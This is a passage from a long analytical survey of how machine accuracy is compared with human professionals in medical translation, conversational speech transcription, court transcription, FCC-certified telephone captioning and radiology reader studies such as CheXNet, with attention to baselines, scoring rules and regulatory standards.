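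That worry has held up better than the error rates. In the nurse example, too, a model translates a common word without using the clue beside it. Slator also mentions a 2020 meta-analysis that found no documented case of machine translation causing bad medical advice or another serious health problem. This is mildly reassuring, but such cases would be hard to find. A patient who takes the wrong dose may never learn that the translation was at fault, and the doctor may not be able to read the translation.

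The newer WMT results weaken the department's general claim about error rates but don't replace its evidence. Machines beat professional translators in several languages on news, social media, speech, fiction and similar material. No category was medical, even after the 2026 round added software and fact-checking articles. A good score on an opinion column doesn't show that a model will translate "once a day" correctly every time. The results differ too much between languages to support one answer for all patients. A hospital might reasonably expect a leading model to translate well into Chinese or Russian, but the evidence gives it no reason to expect the same for Maasai.

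In a direct test, professionals and a model would translate the same discharge instructions, professional translators would mark the errors, and clinicians would judge which ones could cause harm. By the calculation used earlier for driverless cars, showing with 95% confidence that a model makes a dangerous error in fewer than one document in 1,000 would require about 3,000 documents with no such errors. Each language would need its own 3,000, and for some languages a hospital might not produce that many in a decade.

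## Error counts for speech recognition and human transcribers

A recording has close to one correct transcript, the words the speakers said, so researchers can count errors instead of asking raters for an opinion. They still need people to write the reference transcript and set the human baseline, and the result depends on how carefully those people work.

### Microsoft's claim and IBM's re-measurement

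In 2016, Microsoft claimed human parity in transcribing recorded telephone calls. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) used a test that NIST, the US standards institute, had run in 2000. The test has 20 conversations from Switchboard, a collection of calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and 20 from CallHome, in which people talk to friends and family. Each half contains about 21,000 words.

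For the human baseline, Microsoft added the recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription company "without further comment". One person transcribed each clip from scratch and a second person corrected it. Both transcribers, like the software, heard short clips from one side of the conversation at a time. In the February 2017 revision of the paper, the transcribers had a word error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard and the system had 5.8%, a gap of about 21 words. On CallHome, the rates were 11.3% for the transcribers and 11.0% for the system.

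IBM was competing on the same test, and its researchers thought 5.9% looked high because the usually cited figure for human transcribers was 4%, which came from a "personal communication" without supporting data. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, had the transcription company Appen repeat the measurement more carefully. Appen chose three transcribers based on their past work and taught them the conventions of the reference transcript. Each listened to the audio three or four times, and a senior transcriber then checked the results.

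| Transcript | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, after correction | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's three transcribers, average before checking | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| IBM's three transcribers, average after checking | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Both systems reached parity with Microsoft's human baseline on both halves of the test, but neither matched IBM's best transcriber on either half. IBM called parity on CallHome "a distant dream". IBM's stricter baseline is more credible because IBM could have claimed parity for its own system by accepting Microsoft's.

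The extra checking explains only part of the difference. It lowered the three transcribers' average by about half a point, and on CallHome even the worst transcriber had an error rate of 8.7% before any checking. Stolcke and Droppo (2017) suggest in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that IBM's transcribers did better on CallHome because they could hear the whole conversation. They also point out that IBM chose its best transcriber by the scores on the test itself, which favours luck as well as skill. Both worked at Microsoft, but the objection is sound, and the average is the fairer baseline for ordinary professional work.

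Neither company measured the limit of human accuracy. Stolcke and Droppo note that more transcribers could have worked on the calls, or conferred about the difficult words. In earlier work on similar calls, very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, and quick ones on 9.6%. Microsoft's 5.9% is the error rate for the kind of transcripts that companies buy, so it is a suitable baseline for deciding whether to replace that service, but a court that needs a near-perfect record should use a stricter one.

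In August 2017, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best transcriber. But 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers in the test also appear in the training recordings, and IBM's researchers thought that this helped the software. Stolcke and Droppo found that Microsoft's 2016 system made more errors on the four new speakers (7.5%, against 5.9% on the others). The human transcribers did too (7.7% against 6.0%), although they had not trained on any of the speakers, so those four people were probably harder to understand, though four speakers are too few to be sure. The journal version of Microsoft's 2016 paper was retitled *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, and it described such systems only as "approximating human parity" when they had enough matching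 training data.

### How scoring rules change the error rate

Before scoring, researchers have to decide whether "gonna" matches "going to" and whether a missing "um" is an error. Stolcke and Droppo adjusted the human transcripts by trial and error to remove such mismatches, and admit that this was effectively "cheating" in the transcribers' favour. Mansfield, Ng and colleagues later rescored the same transcripts, supplied by Microsoft, for *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (2021). They could not reproduce the published error rates because Microsoft had not described its clean-up in detail.

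For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues hired a linguist to correct the reference transcript and then loosened some scoring rules. These changes lowered the error rate of a later IBM research system from 4.63% to 2.30%, although its output stayed the same. Most of the corrections concerned contractions. The official script had expanded every "I'm" into "I am", so one misheard word could count as two errors.

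Four paid human transcription services were scored against the same corrected reference. The two that labelled the speakers had error rates of 4.33% and 4.84%. The two that didn't had error rates of 11.72% and 12.95%, mainly because they left words out. About 97% of the words that each of the four services wrote were correct. Microsoft's commercial software had an error rate of 4.50%, between those of the two better human services, and cost about three cents a minute, compared with $1.25 and $2.75.

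The study has biases in both directions. Its researchers work for Mod9, a speech recognition company, but the linguist could consult the four human transcripts and none of the machine ones, which probably helped the human transcribers wherever the audio was ambiguous. IBM's 2.30% is the least realistic figure, because its researchers had tuned the system on the test set and gave it the start and end times of each utterance. The commercial programs worked from whole recordings, so their results are better evidence that software had caught up with paid transcribers on this kind of call.

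Scoring problems can be much larger in other languages. *REMORA* (2026), a study of a voice-based memory assistant, tested speech that mixes Hindi and English. The reference transcripts used the Devanagari script and the program wrote in Latin letters, so the scoring counted correctly recognised words as errors. The paper therefore treats the result only as an upper bound.

### Different kinds of error

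Mansfield and colleagues found that people mostly leave words out, while software more often writes the wrong word. On CallHome, Microsoft's system omitted 49% fewer words than the transcribers. But it was 80% more likely to misrecognise a content word, such as a noun or a main verb, and about three times as likely to insert one nobody had said. The transcribers missed over 13% of conversational words, such as "um" and "uh-huh", perhaps because they didn't think them worth typing.

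Readers can't easily tell a machine's transcription errors from a human's. At a 2017 conference, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts, one by a human and one by a machine, and asked which was which. The visitors, most of whom knew something about speech technology, were right in 188 of 353 attempts (53%), which is not significantly better than guessing.

Even so, the kind of error can matter more than the number, as with the dropped "not" in the chest-pain example. A wrong word can be as serious as a missing one. If a witness says, "Well, I can't say he was in the blue car," a transcriber who leaves out "Well" and a program that writes "can" for "can't" each make one error in ten words, but only the program's error reverses the testimony. In the Microsoft data, the system's most common substitution was writing a word like "uh-huh" where the speaker had said "uh".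 The system did this 74 times in the whole test, and the transcribers did it nine times. This hardly matters on a call between friends, but in a police interview it could turn a hesitation into a yes.

One remedy is to count errors in important words separately. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) reports a separate error rate for sums of money, because in a negotiation "those are the words that cost money". A court could do the same for names, dates, numbers and negatives.

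Software can also correct a speaker's mistakes when the transcript should keep them. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (2025) tested WhisperX, a tool based on OpenAI's Whisper, on recordings of people misspeaking. WhisperX sometimes wrote the word the speaker had meant to say, especially when the speaker had broken off partway through the wrong one. This is helpful in meeting notes, but in testimony it could hide that a witness started to say one name and switched to another, which a lawyer may want to ask about.

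### Speakers the software understands less well

The Switchboard result covers a narrow group of speakers and a familiar kind of call. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford and Georgetown tested software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 42 white and 73 Black Americans. The average word error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers, according to Digital Watch's *Speech recognition systems present racial disparities, study finds*. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that the programs got at least half the words wrong, making the transcripts too poor to use, in over 20% of the Black speakers' samples and fewer than 2% of the white speakers'.

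The study used human transcripts as the reference standard, so it can't show whether professional transcribers also make more errors with Black speakers. It does show that a system with an acceptable average error rate could still be nearly useless for some of the people it records.

Those five systems are now old, but more recent software still has trouble with clear recordings. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) ran videos with standard and non-standard American accents through seven popular services. Google Meet had the highest average error rate, 31%, despite little background noise. Viewers who saw subtitles with errors also rated the speaker lower, so viewers may blame speakers for the software's mistakes.

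### Invented text

OpenAI promoted Whisper, which it released in 2022, as having near "human level robustness and accuracy". In an Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2024), more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers said that Whisper sometimes made up whole sentences.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper invents text. In April and May 2023 they ran 13,140 short clips of American English through Whisper twice, looked for added text that changed between the runs, and checked it by hand. They found invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. They classified 38% of these transcripts as harmful, for example because they described violence or made up a health condition. When one speaker described a boy with an umbrella, Whisper added that "he killed a number of people". The true rate may have been higher, because the method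 missed invented text that was the same in both runs. The Pulitzer Center and a Cornell University research centre funded the study.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and in 1.2% of clips from other speakers. The likely reason is that people with aphasia pause more, and Whisper tended to fill pauses with invented text. A hospital that records stroke patients could therefore expect more invented text than a company that records sales calls.

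These invented words would barely change the word error rate. The clips averaged about 14 words, so adding ten invented words to 1.4% of them would raise the rate by about one percentage point. A developer could offset that by making the system slightly more accurate on ordinary words.

When the researchers reran the 187 clips in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it invented text for only 12 of them. Chance doesn't explain the drop, because Whisper had invented text in 312 of 374 earlier attempts on the same clips. Rival programs from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced no comparable inventions on those clips. But the researchers had chosen the clips because Whisper failed on them, and the rivals might fail on others.

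Whisper still has this problem. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested it on recordings without speech, and the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of them, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 86.9% on a different set of speechless recordings and cut it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals. These rates don't apply to ordinary conversation, but court and clinic recordings contain long silences. Word error rate can't be calculated for a recording without speech, because it divides the number of errors by the number of words spoken, which is zero.

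### Current systems in noise, whispers and meetings

Two programs with similar error rates on clear speech can have very different rates on difficult speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems on live dictation. Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same error rate when one speaker read English in a quiet room (7.4% and 7.3%). When the same speaker whispered, the rates were 34.7% and 8.8%. On whispered recordings of 107 other people, four systems lost between 7% and 31% of the words, while six lost under 2%. Settings also affected accuracy. One model's error rate fell from 32% to 6% when the researchers relaxed the separate program that decided when somebody was speaking.

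In *REMORA*, background noise raised the error rate steadily, and almost all the extra errors were wrong words rather than missing ones. This makes noise more dangerous than it seems, because readers can often notice a missing word but have no reason to suspect a plausible wrong one.

Meetings remain much harder than dictation. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) compared seven systems on recordings with several speakers.

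| System | Clean audio | Noisy audio | CHiME-6 (dinner parties) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 30.4% | 35.8% | 35.0% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 31.9% | 39.7% | 39.9% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | 39.3% | 47.0% | 53.1% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 31.7% | 50.3% | 82.6% |
| WhisperX large-v2 | 37.2% | 45.9% | 82.9% |

The other two systems, Parakeet and Qwen3-ASR, fell between the best and worst in every column. People would make errors on these recordings too, but there is no human baseline to show how many. As a rough guide, *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites human error rates of 1.3% to 6.3% for English broadcasts, interviews and meetings. Unless the dinner parties are several times harder for people to transcribe than those recordings were, the software is still well short of parity when people talk over one another.

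Software does much better on radio. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compared machine and human transcripts of 600 clips from American stations. A second person also transcribed 100 of the clips. The software's transcripts differed from the human ones by 5.14%, and the two people's transcripts differed by 2.57%. This gap, which the paper calls "modest", probably understates how far the software is behind. If the two people made unrelated errors at the same rate, each would be wrong on about 1.3% of words. Subtracting the reference transcriber's 1.3% from the software's 5.14% leaves about 3.9%, or three times the human rate. This estimate is rough because people and software tend to get the same words wrong and the two comparisons used different numbers of clips.

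### Tests in courts

Ireland's Courts Service tested a €170,000 transcription system on recordings from courthouses around the country. Staff checked more than 30,000 words by hand and found 585 errors, according to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026). The service reported a word error rate of 2.2%, although those counts give slightly under 2%. Poor audio caused far more trouble than regional accents. The result is strong, especially compared with the meeting tests, perhaps because people in court mostly speak in turn. But the service was evaluating its own project, and the published figures include no human baseline. The service uses the system to help judges and staff search recordings, and tells them to check anything they rely on against the audio. It does not intend to replace its outside transcribers.

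Contractors transcribe Crown Court hearings in England, and a transcript can cost a victim hundreds or thousands of pounds. In April 2026 the government announced a study of whether Justice Transcribe, the justice ministry's own software, could meet the required accuracy standards at lower cost. The announcement, *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*, describes a test against a fixed standard, so a pass would not show that the software matches the contractors unless the study also measures their accuracy. The Law Gazette reports that the courts service had already piloted transcription software with immigration judges and called the early findings "encouraging". In October, Scottish Legal News' *England* reported an estimate by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, that Justice Transcribe could save probation staff 450,000 hours a year, but this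 is not evidence of the software's accuracy.

Vendors' figures need particular care. VIDIZMO, which sells software for managing digital evidence, describes a pilot in Philippine courts from July 2023 to September 2024 in which accuracy rose from 70% to "as high as 95 percent". The highest figure from a pilot is weak evidence of accuracy in a typical hearing. More usefully, the company advises courts to test software on a routine hearing, a hearing with a remote participant and their worst recording from the past month, since a test on a vendor's sample only shows how the software performs on "the vendor's audio".

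Court reporters have the opposite interest. The ABA Journal's *Court reporters are fighting back against generative AI* recalls the murder trial of Alex Murdaugh, a South Carolina lawyer, where a rough transcript that the defence ordered from a digital recording proved "not of much use". That shows the danger of relying on a poor recording, whether a person or a machine transcribes it. Ohio's court reporters' association questioned the reliability of AI when a family court in Summit County adopted it to save money. WYSU (2024) reported that the court had one reporter left and ten magistrates whose hearings went ahead without a reporter. If somebody wanted a transcript, the reporter had to work from the recording afterwards.

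The right human baseline for Summit County is therefore a reporter listening to a recording, and software could match that reporter more easily than one in the courtroom. A reporter in the courtroom can see who is speaking and ask a witness to repeat an answer. Testing reporters and software on the same audio files would remove both advantages, much as Microsoft's short clips kept its transcribers from hearing the rest of the conversation. To learn whether software could replace reporters who attend hearings, a court would have to test both at the same live hearings and have independent listeners write the reference transcript.

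## A regulator's tests of automatic telephone captions

The FCC has tested human-assisted and automatic telephone captioning services in a laboratory. The results helped it decide whether to certify ClearCaptions, a company that already used communications assistants to caption calls. In September 2020 ClearCaptions applied to use speech recognition alone, which the FCC had allowed in principle since 2018. It planned to start with calls received when every assistant was busy, and to automate more as it became "more comfortable" with the quality.

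### The laboratory results

MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, operates the FCC's National Test Lab. The lab measured how accurate the captions were and how long they took to appear. The FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2021), the order that approved the application, gives these results across several types of call:

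| Measure | ClearCaptions, software only | Human-assisted services, average |
|---|---|---|
| Median word error rate | 3.5% to 14.8% | 8.9% to 19.5% |
| Median caption delay | 2.8 to 6.1 seconds | 5.2 to 17.8 seconds |

The shorter delay matters in a conversation. If captions run almost 18 seconds behind, the other person may ask a question and give up waiting for an answer before the question appears on the screen.

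Ranges are a crude way to compare services, though. ClearCaptions' worst accuracy figure (14.8%) is worse than the best human-assisted figure (8.9%), and without results for each type of call, a reader can't tell whether the software did better on all of them. The order gives no sample size or confidence interval for the laboratory tests. According to a footnote, ClearCaptions had already tried its software on four of the five call scripts the lab used. Nothing in the order suggests that the company adjusted the software to suit the scripts, but new scripts would have ruled that out.

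### Certification without an accuracy standard

The rules set no maximum word error rate, so no error rate would have automatically disqualified ClearCaptions. They required "competent" typing, grammar and spelling, and a verbatim transcript. Captions had to keep up with the speaker, but the rules set no specific time limit. Other requirements were more precise. For example, companies had to answer 85% of calls within ten seconds.

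FCC staff judged the evidence as a whole. They noted that the laboratory results were "comparable" to those of three companies that the FCC had conditionally certified in 2020.

| Service | Word error rate in the laboratory |
|---|---|
| MachineGenius | 2.7% to 8.2% |
| InnoCaption | 4.2% to 12.0% |
| ClearCaptions | 3.5% to 14.8% |
| Clarity | 6.3% to 35.9% |
| Human-assisted services, average | 8.9% to 19.5% |

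Clarity's highest error rate was more than one error for every three words spoken, nearly twice the highest human-assisted rate. After Clarity's approval, almost any later applicant could call its results comparable to those of a certified company. ClearCaptions didn't need such a lenient comparison, since its results were much better than Clarity's. But a fixed maximum error rate, or a rule that software must match human assistants, would have forced the FCC to state how many errors were too many.

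### Why assistants were a weak human baseline

Human-assisted captions usually depended on speech recognition too, as the FCC's *TRS Fund Support for internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024) notes. Both the assistant who repeated the caller's words and the program that transcribed them could make mistakes, and the program couldn't start until the assistant had spoken.

If an assistant repeats 96% of a caller's words correctly and the program recognises 95% of what the assistant says, then 0.96 × 0.95 = 91.2% of the words are captioned correctly, an error rate of about 9% before any corrections. A program that transcribes the caller directly with 93% accuracy would beat this service, even though it gets fewer of the caller's words right than the assistant does.

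Repeating the words also helped when a caller had a strong accent, because the assistant could understand the caller and repeat the words in a voice that the program knew well. Software that works alone has to transcribe every caller's voice directly.

The laboratory's baseline was the captions that software would replace, which an assistant and a program produced together. This was the right baseline for someone choosing between the two services, but beating it doesn't show that a service has achieved functional equivalence, which is the legal aim.

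Stenographers who type captions without speech recognition might have provided a stronger baseline. InnoCaption, which offered such a service, asked the FCC to pay a higher rate for it. The FCC refused in 2024, partly because it had no definitive evidence that these captions were better than those from other human-assisted services.

### The company's own tests

ClearCaptions also ran 600 test calls, putting each of ten scripts through its software 30 times and through its assistants 30 times. The scripts included personal calls, business calls and automated phone menus, with four accents and with clear audio, static or background noise. The software was more accurate on average for nine of the ten scripts. ClearCaptions estimated a 73.65% chance that software would caption an individual call more accurately than an assistant would.

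The company's six hundred calls used only ten scripted conversations. Repeating a script shows how much the results vary on that script, but is little guide to other calls. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the result. If software and assistants were equally likely to win each script, one or the other would win at least nine of the ten only about 2% of the time. The choice of scripts is a bigger concern. ClearCaptions designed them to represent more than 80% of its users' calls, which could leave out up to a fifth, possibly including the hardest.

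ClearCaptions told the FCC that it would consider software to have reached "parity or better" once a call was more likely than not to improve. This definition ignores the size of each gain or loss. Suppose that, out of 100 calls, accuracy rises by one percentage point on 74 and falls by ten points on 26. The software would easily meet the definition, even though average accuracy would fall by almost two points. The bad calls may also keep happening to the same people, such as a user whose sister has a strong accent.

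Cositics, a consulting firm that ClearCaptions hired, looked at whether errors changed the meaning of a sentence.

| Measure | ClearCaptions, software only | Human-assisted services, average |
|---|---|---|
| Missing words that changed the meaning | 0.32 | 1.69 |
| Wrong words that changed the meaning | 2.69 | 3.56 |
| All missing words | 0.51 | 2.82 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.3% | 97.5% |

The software did better mostly because it left out fewer words. It had 81% fewer harmful omissions than the human-assisted services, but only 24% fewer harmful substitutions. As in Microsoft's transcription tests, people tended to omit words, while software tended to substitute wrong ones.

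The accuracy scores are higher than they would be under word error rate because they leave out errors that don't change the meaning. ClearCaptions scored between 85.2% and 96.5% in the FCC's laboratory when accuracy is calculated as 100% minus the word error rate. MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024), the report of a working group on caption quality, warns that a measure on which services score 97% to 99% could overstate how well they perform.

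### Two years of conditional certification

In April 2021 FCC staff certified ClearCaptions' automatic service for up to two years so they could check how it performed on real calls. The company had to report complaints every quarter, identify automatic calls separately in its monthly reports, and promptly report any changes, including a change of supplier. The FCC could ask for more test results and visit without warning.

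None of this required ClearCaptions to measure its error rate on real calls, and privacy rules would have made that difficult. Captioning companies aren't allowed to keep the content of a call after it ends, so they can't compare the captions with the audio later. Complaints are a poor substitute, because users may not know that a caption was wrong.

On 4 April 2023 the FCC (2023) granted ClearCaptions full certification until 3 April 2028. Its public notice includes no accuracy or complaint figures, so the certification doesn't show that captions on real calls were as accurate as those in the laboratory.

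### Accents, noise and the right to switch to a person

Consumer groups did not oppose the ClearCaptions application in 2021. They wanted the FCC to set standards for software and assistants first, but saw little benefit to users in rejecting one company after approving similar ones. They objected to relying on word error rate alone, and the FCC replied that the Cositics test had dealt with this. They also wanted users to be able to choose between software and an assistant, but FCC staff answered that only the commissioners could decide whether to require that choice.

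In May 2024, TDI, NAD and HLAA, three organisations representing people who are deaf or hard of hearing, petitioned the FCC for a rule that would let users switch to a communications assistant (CA) during a call. Their main argument, in *Reply Comments of Accessibility Organizations* (2024), is that averages don't show how badly software works for some people, such as callers with certain accents or medical conditions, or those in noisy places. ClearCaptions had itself told the FCC that calls like these "should be transferred to CAs". It also reported that 89% of the automatic calls it evaluated in June 2021 had an accuracy of 95%. If that means at least 95%, about one call in nine was less accurate than that.

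The FCC accepts part of this argument. In 2024 it cited research suggesting that speech recognition may be biased against some voices, and that assistants may improve accuracy on "a substantial portion of calls".

Some companies replied that users can already choose a provider that employs assistants. The petitioners point out that nobody can change provider in the middle of a call, and that people in prisons and emergency shelters may have to use whichever service the institution has chosen. This is a good answer, because a user often learns only during the call that the software can't recognize the caller's speech.

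ClearCaptions argued that users might not know which method would work better, and said that its system switches to an assistant when software seems likely to do badly. Nagish, another captioning company, objected to the cost of setting up call centres and training assistants. According to the petitioners, three leading companies supported letting users switch. One of them, CaptionCall, was willing to work out how to sell assistants' services to companies that had none.

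A switch button would solve only part of the problem. Users can see when captions turn into nonsense, but they are less likely to notice a fluent sentence with the wrong dosage. A company could also offer automatic switching, which might catch some of the calls that users miss if the system can detect when it is likely to fail.

### Attempts to set a standard

The FCC proposed numerical standards for accuracy and delay in October 2020, before it certified ClearCaptions. The FCC's *Captioned Telephone Services Quality Metrics* (2021), a summary of the proposal, defines word error rate in the usual way. Under the proposal, accuracy would be measured on the captions that arrive within the permitted delay, so a company couldn't improve its score by taking longer.

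Caption delay is hard to measure because captions can change after they appear. Suppose a caption first reads "Take fifty pills", and three seconds later changes to "Take fifteen pills". If the FCC timed the first version, companies would have an incentive to rush out inaccurate captions and fix them later. Timing the final version would give them less reason to correct mistakes at all.

The proposal also left open what the maximum error rate should be. The FCC could base it on how accurate captions must be for users to hold a natural conversation, but it would first have to find that out. It could act sooner by basing the maximum on the error rates companies already achieved, and revise it later. But meeting that maximum might only show that captions were no worse than existing ones, even if they were still too inaccurate for natural conversation.

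MITRE set up its working group in February 2023, with members from captioning companies, universities and organisations for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Its final report, in June 2024, recommended starting a formal process to develop standards, and proposed using word error rate until a better measure was available. The Global Alliance of Speech-to-Text Captioning, a trade body for captioners, objected to using word error rate alone and argued that the lowest accuracy companies can achieve should not become the minimum requirement.

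The voting members, who included a ClearCaptions vice president, agreed unanimously that captions good enough for functional equivalence "may not be achievable today" by any measure. This applies to assistants as well as software, so it is no reason to prefer either. Software could therefore match or beat the assistants and still fall short of the legal aim. The group advised the FCC to base its standards on what is feasible now, keep those standards separate from what functional equivalence requires, and narrow the gap as technology improves.

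MITRE's proposed test is also more demanding than the ones ClearCaptions passed. MITRE recommends using recordings of natural conversations, not scripts, that companies have never seen. The speakers should include elderly people, children under eight and people with deaf accents. An independent tester would publish the results with confidence intervals, and the FCC would not base decisions on differences that are not statistically significant. MITRE did not survey a large sample of caption users, which it calls "a significant weakness". Without such a survey, nobody knows how many errors users would accept in exchange for faster captions.

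### How payment encouraged automation

While these discussions went on, automatic captioning grew from about 15% of captioned minutes in July 2021 to 85% in December 2023. It averaged 74.6% over 2023, and companies projected 84.5% for 2024.

These figures don't show that users found software better. Until 2024 the FCC paid companies $1.30 a minute for either method, although in 2023 automatic captions cost them an average of $0.60 a minute and human-assisted captions $1.04. A company therefore earned $0.70 a minute above its costs with software and $0.26 with an assistant. Some users also seem to have wanted a person, since companies that let users choose had a substantially higher share of human-assisted minutes than companies that chose for them.

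The FCC introduced separate rates in 2024 to save money and to give companies more reason to keep their human assistants. Some companies wanted it to set quality standards first, but it replied that it didn't need them to see that it was paying too much for automatic captions. The first rates were $1.17 for automatic captions and $1.35 for human-assisted ones. The FCC's June order, *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), set them at $0.95 and $1.45 from July 2026.

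The new rates reduce the incentive to automate but may not remove it. For 2024, companies projected costs of $0.65 a minute for automatic captions and $1.32 for human-assisted ones. At those costs, the old single rate made an automatic minute 67 cents more profitable than a human-assisted one. The 2026 rates cut the difference to 17 cents. Companies that pay assistants at least $18.38 an hour receive another 23 cents a minute, which could reverse the incentive if the higher wages don't use it up.

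### The 2026 proposal on text relay

The FCC is now considering similar questions for text relay, in which a deaf user types messages and reads the other person's replies. In late 2024 it certified InnoCaption and Nagish to provide this service with software alone. Speech recognition transcribes the hearing person's words, and a synthetic voice reads the user's messages aloud.

The FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), a proposal released in January, states that automatic captions "frequently approach or surpass the accuracy of human captioning". It cites laboratory tests of companies that applied for certification. The tests support this claim for the kinds of call they included, but the concerns about accents, noise and the human baseline still apply.

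The FCC asks whether text relay needs a stricter accuracy standard than captions. There is a good case for one, because most caption users can hear part of the conversation, while most text relay users depend entirely on the text. The FCC also asks whether to withhold payment from companies that perform badly, and whether every text relay service should have to offer a human assistant. According to the proposal, numerical standards for captions are still in development, more than five years after the FCC first proposed them. The proposal mentions the 2024 petition on switching to an assistant but announces no decision on it.

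## Studies in which software and doctors read the same medical images

A biopsy or later illness can often show whether a patient had a disease. In a reader study, researchers can therefore give software and doctors the same stored images and count how often each was right.

### How a reader study works

Suppose a company collects stored mammograms to compare its software with radiologists. If six women in 1,000 have cancer, a random sample of 1,000 mammograms will contain about six cancers, too few to measure sensitivity. Researchers therefore usually add diseased cases, a practice called enrichment.

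Enrichment makes a study affordable but changes some results, such as the share of flagged images that show cancer. If a program has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and half the images in the study show cancer, 90% of the images it flags will show cancer. In ordinary screening, where six in every 1,000 women have cancer, it would flag 5.4 of those six and about 99 healthy women, so only about 5% of the flagged women would have cancer.

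Researchers set the reference standard for each image, which is the diagnosis treated as correct, using a biopsy, a later examination or a panel of doctors. Panel members should not also be readers in the study, because they would be scored against answers they helped decide.

Several radiologists each read every image. Using several radiologists shows how much they differ, and giving them the same images ensures that nobody gets an easier set. For each image, a radiologist usually decides whether the patient needs further tests and rates how suspicious the image looks, for example from 0 to 100. Researchers calculate sensitivity and specificity from the decisions.

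The ratings are used to calculate the area under a curve, or AUC. A reader who sends patients for tests at a lower level of suspicion catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is 1 for a perfect reader and 0.5 for one who guesses. It also equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. If three diseased cases get ratings of 90, 70 and 40, and four healthy ones get 60, 30, 20 and 10, the diseased case has the higher rating in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 11 ÷ 12, or 0.92.

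The AUC is useful for comparing readers who use different thresholds for calling an image abnormal, but it measures how well they rank images by likelihood of disease, not the decisions that affect patients. A program can have a higher AUC than a radiologist and still miss more cancers if its developer sets the threshold too high.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which is non-binding guidance, covers software that marks suspicious areas for a doctor to check. Studies of such software usually compare doctors with and without it, which does not test parity. But most of the FDA's advice would improve a parity study too.

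The company should choose its measures and success criteria before the study begins. The FDA recommends reporting a measure based on the ROC curve, such as the AUC, along with sensitivity and specificity. The readers should resemble the doctors who will use the product, and a few colleagues from one clinic may not be representative. Confidence intervals should account for differences between readers as well as between cases. If doctors read the same images twice, the sessions should be at least four weeks apart so that they don't remember the answers.

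A company may deliberately add difficult cases, but the FDA advises against choosing cases by how the software performs on them. It also discourages testing retrained software on images from an earlier test. A company that does reuse images should draw them at random from a growing collection, limit how often it uses each one, and show its developers only summary results.

### CheXNet and pneumonia

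In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) at Stanford University reported that their program detected pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They trained it on 98,637 chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health, and compared it with four Stanford radiologists on 420 other X-rays from the same collection. The radiologists had between four and 28 years of experience.

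The study had no biopsy or laboratory test to show who really had pneumonia. Each X-ray had five opinions, one from each radiologist and one from CheXNet. The researchers scored each of the five readers against the other four, treating each of those four in turn as correct. Their measure was the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × cases both call pneumonia ÷ (cases the first reader calls pneumonia + cases the second does)

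CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387, a statistically significant difference. The best radiologist scored 0.442, slightly above CheXNet.

These scores measure agreement between readers, not whether their diagnoses were correct. The published figures also show how well the radiologists agreed with one another, because F1 is the same whichever reader is treated as correct. The scores from the radiologists' 16 comparisons add up to about 6.18. The four comparisons with CheXNet account for 1.74 of that, so the 12 between radiologists average 0.37. If two radiologists each diagnosed pneumonia in 50 patients, a score of 0.37 would mean that only 18 or 19 patients received the diagnosis from both.

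CheXNet therefore agreed with the radiologists more than they agreed with one another. That is an achievement, but it doesn't show that CheXNet was better at finding pneumonia, because a program could do the same by learning what a typical radiologist would say, without any individual's quirks.

The training labels were also open to dispute. Software had extracted them from radiologists' written reports, so an error in the report or the extraction would produce a wrong label. Even a correctly extracted label would depend on what the radiologist knew about the patient. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that a radiologist who sees an abnormality and knows the patient has a fever and a cough may call it pneumonia, but without that information might use a vaguer term such as "infiltration".

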